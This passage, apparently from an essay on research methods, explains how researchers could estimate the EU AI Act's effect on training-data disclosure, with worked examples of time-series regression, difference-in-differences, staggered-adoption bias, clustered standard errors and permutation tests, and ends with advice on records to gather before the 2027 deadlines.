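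For the AI Act, the outcome could be the share of each month's new models that have a summary on release. The Act has two important dates, so the regression needs a jump and a change of slope at each:

Y = a + b·t + c₁·D + d₁·D·t + c₂·E + d₂·E·(t − 12) + error

Here Y is the share in a given month and t is the number of months since August 2025, with negative values for earlier months. D is 0 before August 2025 and 1 from then on, and E does the same for August 2026. The jump when the duty began is c₁, and d₁ is the change in monthly growth from that date. For enforcement, the jump is c₂ and the change in growth is d₂. (Lopez Bernal and colleagues count time from the start of the study in the slope term. Counting from the event makes the coefficient equal to the jump on that date.)

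Suppose 10% of new models had a summary in August 2025 and the share then rose by 1 point a month. On that trend it would reach 22% in August 2026 and 26% in December. If it instead jumps to 50% in August and then grows by 3 points a month, it reaches 62% in December. The jump c₂ is 28 points and the extra growth d₂ is 2 points a month, so the estimated effect of enforcement by December is:

28 + (4 × 2) = 36 points = 62 − 26

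A before-and-after comparison estimates the Act's causal effect only if the earlier trend would have continued without it. For the date the disclosure duty began, researchers have no useful earlier trend unless they count the required facts developers disclosed instead of the forms they completed. The date enforcement begins is more promising because the share of developers making the disclosures could vary during the year before it.

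But other changes around August 2026 could also have affected what developers disclosed. The Act's rules on chatbot notices and deepfake labels mostly began to apply on the same day as enforcement. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that on 8 July the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, opened a consultation on draft guidelines about web scraping for generative AI. The guidelines confirm that the GDPR applies to scraping. A developer that changed how it described its crawler that summer may have been responding to the AI Act's enforcement or to the Board's guidelines. The AI Office made its first formal requests on 24 August, and monthly data can't separate their effect from that of the start of enforcement.

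There are also few data. AI Accountability Lab's lists of found and missing summaries have 114 entries, excluding Microsoft's 12 older models. If nearly all of the listed models came out after the duty began, that is about seven a month, so one extra summary would raise the share of a month's models with summaries by about 14 percentage points. By comparison, the Italian study had 600 to 1,100 admissions every month. Lopez Bernal and colleagues set no minimum number of months, but they warn that a study covering few months may be too weak to detect a real effect.

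They also want researchers to decide in advance whether they expect a jump, a change of slope or a delayed response. Choosing the shape after seeing the data makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect. It is already too late to do this for August 2026, because everyone interested has seen the counts, but researchers can still make predictions for the duties that start in 2027.

A change in how researchers collect the data can also look like an effect, especially if it coincides with the event. For example, part of the rise in the Dublin lab's counts may come from more thorough searching. Researchers should also record what was public when each model was released. A researcher who collected everything in December 2026 would score GPT-5.2 as documented from the start, even though its summary is dated after its release.

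### Required and voluntary items in the same documents

Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest strengthening a time series with a control outcome, which the event should not affect but other causes would. AI documents contain many possible control outcomes, because the template requires some facts and lets the provider choose whether to disclose others. Comparing the two kinds of fact within the same company accounts for anything that makes that company more or less open in general.

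In an invented example, providers disclose 20% of the required items before the Act and 50% afterwards. Over the same period, the share of voluntary items they disclose falls from 40% to 35%. The difference-in-differences is:

(50 − 20) − (35 − 40) = 30 + 5 = 35 points

The calculation assumes that without the Act, both kinds of item would have changed by the same amount. If companies were becoming more secretive about everything, the required items would also have dropped by 5 points, and 35 is correct. But companies may have cut the voluntary items because of the Act, perhaps because the staff who used to write detailed technical reports now spend their time on the form. In that case, neither share would have changed without the Act. The true effect on required items would be 30 points, and the subtraction would wrongly add to it the 5-point drop in voluntary disclosure that the Act caused.

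The comparison can also underestimate the effect. A company that has gathered its records for the form may decide to publish some voluntary facts as well. If the voluntary share had risen to 45%, the estimate would be 25 points, even though the effect on required items was still 30 points.

A researcher can check whether companies that had just filled in the form cut their voluntary disclosures more than companies that hadn't. If they did, it is more likely that the form replaced those disclosures. If both groups cut equally, a general trend towards secrecy is the better explanation.

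It is safer to compare required items with voluntary ones on the same subject, and the European Commission's template makes several such pairs possible. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* has nine indicators on computing, covering topics such as hardware and energy use, with a baseline from before the duty. But copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data and have no obvious effect on whether they disclose their electricity use, so disclosures about data and computing would probably have changed differently even without the Act.

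| Subject | Required item | Voluntary item |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three size bands | The number of tokens |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and its type | Who licensed it |
| Crawled websites | The top 10% of domains | Other domains and individual pages |
| Mix of sources | Which kinds of source | How much each kind contributed |

Close pairs have a drawback, because a company is more likely to disclose one item in place of the other when both are on the same subject. Some voluntary items, such as the names of licensed sources, are also so rare that they can hardly become rarer. If developers became more secretive, they could disclose fewer of the required items while the voluntary ones stayed near zero, and the estimate of the Act's effect would be too low.

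California's law also covers some of the items the EU form requires, so a careful study would report separately on the items that only the EU form requires. With that restriction, this is probably the most useful of the four designs, because it doesn't need exact publication dates or a developer that the AI Act doesn't cover.

### Models that developers don't offer in the EU

A company does not have to publish a summary for a model that it never places on the EU market. Such models seem to offer a comparison group, like the neighbouring town in the café example, but the comparison again assumes parallel trends.

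A developer that writes a fuller account of its data for Europe may use the same text for a model it sells only in America, which would make a comparison between the two markets underestimate the Act's effect. Suppose the share of required facts that developers disclose rises from 20% to 50% for models on the EU market and from 20% to 40% for other models. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, or 10 points. If half of the 20-point rise outside the EU came from text written for Europe, the real effect is 30 − 10 = 20 points, twice the estimate.

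Developers may respond to the Act by keeping their least documented models out of Europe to avoid describing the data. Those models would then move into the comparison group, so average disclosure would rise in the EU group and fall in the comparison group even though nobody had published anything new. This would make the Act look more effective than it is.

Chinese developers may not be a suitable comparison group, because the duty to publish a summary also covers models that anyone can download for free. The Dublin lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer in August 2026, but many of the others may have been late rather than exempt.

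The contrast between German and English privacy policies suggests a better way to choose comparison documents, which is by their audience. Chinese-language documents for a service available only in China should contain less text written for Europe. They could still change for other reasons, such as Chinese regulation, so researchers would need several years of earlier documents from both groups to see whether the Chinese and European documents had been changing in similar ways before the Act.

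### When the duty reaches providers at different times

Another possible comparison group is providers not yet subject to the duty. A company that released nothing new between August 2025 and March 2026 owed no summary in that period, so it could be compared with companies that did. Statisticians call this staggered adoption, and the comparison can mislead in a way that is easy to miss.

Suppose that provider A comes under the duty in month 1 and provider B in month 2, and that the Act is the only cause of any change in their disclosure scores. The table gives those scores.

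| | Month 0 | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Provider B | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In month 1, A gains 10 points and B gains none, so the difference correctly gives an effect of 10. In month 2, B gains 10 points, but A gains 20 because it is still improving its documents. Using A as the comparison for B therefore gives an effect of 10 − 20 = −10. The usual regression, two-way fixed effects, allows for a different level for each provider and a common shift in each month. With these six numbers, it combines the two comparisons and gives an effect of exactly zero, although the Act raised both providers' scores.

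Newer methods avoid this by using only providers that are not yet under the duty as the comparison. To test how much the choice of method matters in practice, Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-estimated 1,430 results from 116 economics papers with the help of AI agents. Switching from the usual regression to a newer method changed the sign of the estimate in 14.9% of comparisons with one method and 12.0% with another. Much of this was noise, as the sign changed and the two estimates differed by a statistically significant amount in only 3.9% and 2.8% of comparisons.

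That is fairly reassuring for economists but less so for a study of the AI Act. In the average result Hull examined, about 40% of the units never came under the policy, but there is no such group among the leading AI developers. He also left out studies with fewer than ten effective clusters (groups of related observations, here the models of one provider) or with one cluster that made up more than a quarter of the data. Microsoft is at that limit, with 20 of the 80 summaries the Dublin lab has found.

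Wrong dates add further error. *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* (2025) proves that the usual regression is biased when researchers misjudge who is under a policy or when people respond to it early, even if the policy affects everyone equally. Both could happen here, because a "new" model may legally be an update, and a provider may draft its summary months before releasing the model. The newer methods will also have no comparisons left from August 2027, when the duty extends to older models.

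### Eighty summaries from 28 providers

All these designs share the problem of small numbers. The 80 summaries come from only 28 providers, and summaries from one provider tend to be alike. Medical researchers deal with the same problem when they assign whole clinics to a treatment instead of individual patients. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, review the corrections. The simplest is the formula for the effective number of cases, used earlier for the models in the *MÖVE* benchmark. With an average of 80 ÷ 28 = 2.86 summaries per provider and a correlation of 0.8 within providers, it gives:

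80 ÷ (1 + 1.86 × 0.8) = 80 ÷ 2.49 ≈ 32

The 0.8 is an assumption, but it has some support. AI Accountability Lab gave all eight of Anthropic's graded summaries a D+ for usefulness, although Microsoft's grades varied more, from C to F.

An effective number of 32 is still too high for the most obvious analysis, which counts every summary equally. The formula assumes that providers have similar numbers of summaries, but Microsoft has 20, Anthropic has nine and 12 providers have one each. Rutterford and colleagues recommend a correction when the standard deviation of cluster sizes (here, summaries per provider) is more than 23% of their mean, and here it is over 130%. With the correction, the effective number is about 12. Averaging within each provider first, so that Microsoft counts once, raises it to about 30.

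The table shows the margin of error on a share of 50%. Its last row treats the privacy policies that Linden and colleagues studied as independent, which slightly understates their margin of error.

| What the study counts | Effective number | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 summaries, wrongly treated as independent | 80 | ±11 points |
| 80 summaries, each counted equally | 12 | ±28 points |
| 28 providers, each counted equally | 30 | ±18 points |
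| Privacy policies before and after the GDPR | 6,278 | ±1 point |

A study of AI documents could therefore detect a jump of 40 points, but not one as small as the net gain of 4.8 points that Linden and colleagues found in EU privacy policies' compliance.

### Leaving out one provider at a time

The simplest check is to repeat the calculation without each provider in turn. In December, 63% of the 126 models on the lab's lists had a summary. Without Microsoft the share is 57%, and without Google it is 71%. Removing any other provider changes the 63% figure by about two points at most.

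MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models*, explain why this matters. Standard tests find effects that aren't there far too often when one cluster is much larger than the rest, or when only a few clusters come under the policy. They recommend a measure of uncertainty called the jackknife, which uses the results from leaving out each cluster:

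standard error = √[ (G − 1)/G × Σ(estimate without cluster g − full estimate)² ]

G is the number of clusters, which is 32 here because four providers have only missing summaries. For the lab's lists, the formula gives a standard error of about 10.5 points, compared with 4.3 if we treat the 126 models as independent. The margin of error grows from about 8 points to 21. More than four-fifths of the sum under the square root comes from Microsoft and Google, so the results of a study of "AI developers" could easily reflect mainly those two companies' publishing habits.

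### Could luck produce the result?

With so few providers, a permutation test is often safer than a standard one. The researcher repeatedly reshuffles the labels to estimate how often a result this large would appear if the labels made no difference.

A study could compare the change in required items with the change in voluntary items at each of six developers. Suppose the differences are +40, +35, +30, +20, +10 and −5 points, an average of about 22. If the Act had no effect and the two kinds of item were otherwise interchangeable, swapping their labels at any developer would be equally plausible and would reverse the sign of its difference, turning +40 into −40, for example. Six developers with two possible signs each give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Only two have an average at least as high as the observed one: the observed combination and the one in which −5 becomes +5. Under these assumptions,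 the probability of an average at least this high is 2 ÷ 64, or about 3%.

With four companies there would be only 16 combinations. Even if all four differences were positive, the probability could not fall below 1 in 16, or about 6%, so the test could not reach the usual 5% threshold.

A researcher can shuffle dates in a similar way, by pretending that the duty began in each of the other months and measuring the jump there. If August 2026 has the largest jump of 24 months, the probability of that happening by chance is one in 24, provided every month was equally likely to have the largest. The theory behind such tests is simplest when who comes under a policy, and when, is random. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, show that the standard estimate is then an unbiased estimate of a weighted average of the policy's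 effects. But the EU didn't choose its dates at random, and developers choose when to release their models. A permutation test can therefore show that a jump is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can't rule out that a lawsuit or another law caused it.

The fifth premise therefore holds only for large effects, and mainly for facts that no other law requires developers to disclose. A study might show convincingly that the Act made developers name their crawlers, but none of these designs can precisely estimate the Act's effect on disclosure as a whole with the data that exist now.

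### What to collect before the 2027 deadlines

Better records would remove some of these problems, but researchers need to start keeping them soon. On the day a model goes on the EU market, they should save its model page, system card and summary, along with the developer's help pages and privacy policy. They should repeat this after a month and after six months, the longest a provider may wait to update the summary when further training requires it. They should also look beyond the page where a summary ought to be, because AI Accountability Lab found some summaries by accident. The record should include searches that found nothing, so that others can later tell a document that couldn't be found from one nobody looked for.

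Researchers should write the scoring rules before they see the new documents. The 242 questions that Blankvoort and colleagues developed, including 46 on crawled data, are a good starting point. For each question, researchers should specify whether the EU form requires the information, whether another law does, and what counts as too vague. Two people should then score each document independently, with dates and company names removed where possible.

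The plan also needs a rule for shared documents. The European Commission lets one summary cover several models if their contents would be identical, and lets a modified model's summary describe only the added data. If researchers scored that short summary alone, disclosure would appear to have fallen. If the Commission revises the template, researchers should keep scoring the original items and treat any new ones separately.

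| Date | New duty | Baseline to collect now | Possible comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Summaries for models on the market before August 2025 | Everything public about each model's training data | Newer models from the same providers |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment | Product pages, and internal files from willing companies | AI in products under other EU safety laws, until August 2028 |

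The August deadline for older models is the AI Act's closest equivalent to May 2018, when the GDPR took effect. All older models share that deadline, the models themselves stay the same, and the AI Office can already impose fines. Newer models are a fair comparison only if their documentation has stopped changing by then. Otherwise, they could distort the results in the same way that provider A distorted the regression. Researchers should also record which older models companies withdraw before the deadline, since companies may never publish summaries for them.

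The postponement of the high-risk rules has accidentally created a comparison group. For eight months from December 2027, the rules will apply to makers of recruitment software but not to makers of AI for regulated products. The two industries are very different, and the makers of AI for regulated products will be preparing for their own deadline, so a credible comparison needs several measurements from before December 2027. Researchers should also ask companies for their technical files now, because companies may have overwritten the earlier versions by the time the rules apply.
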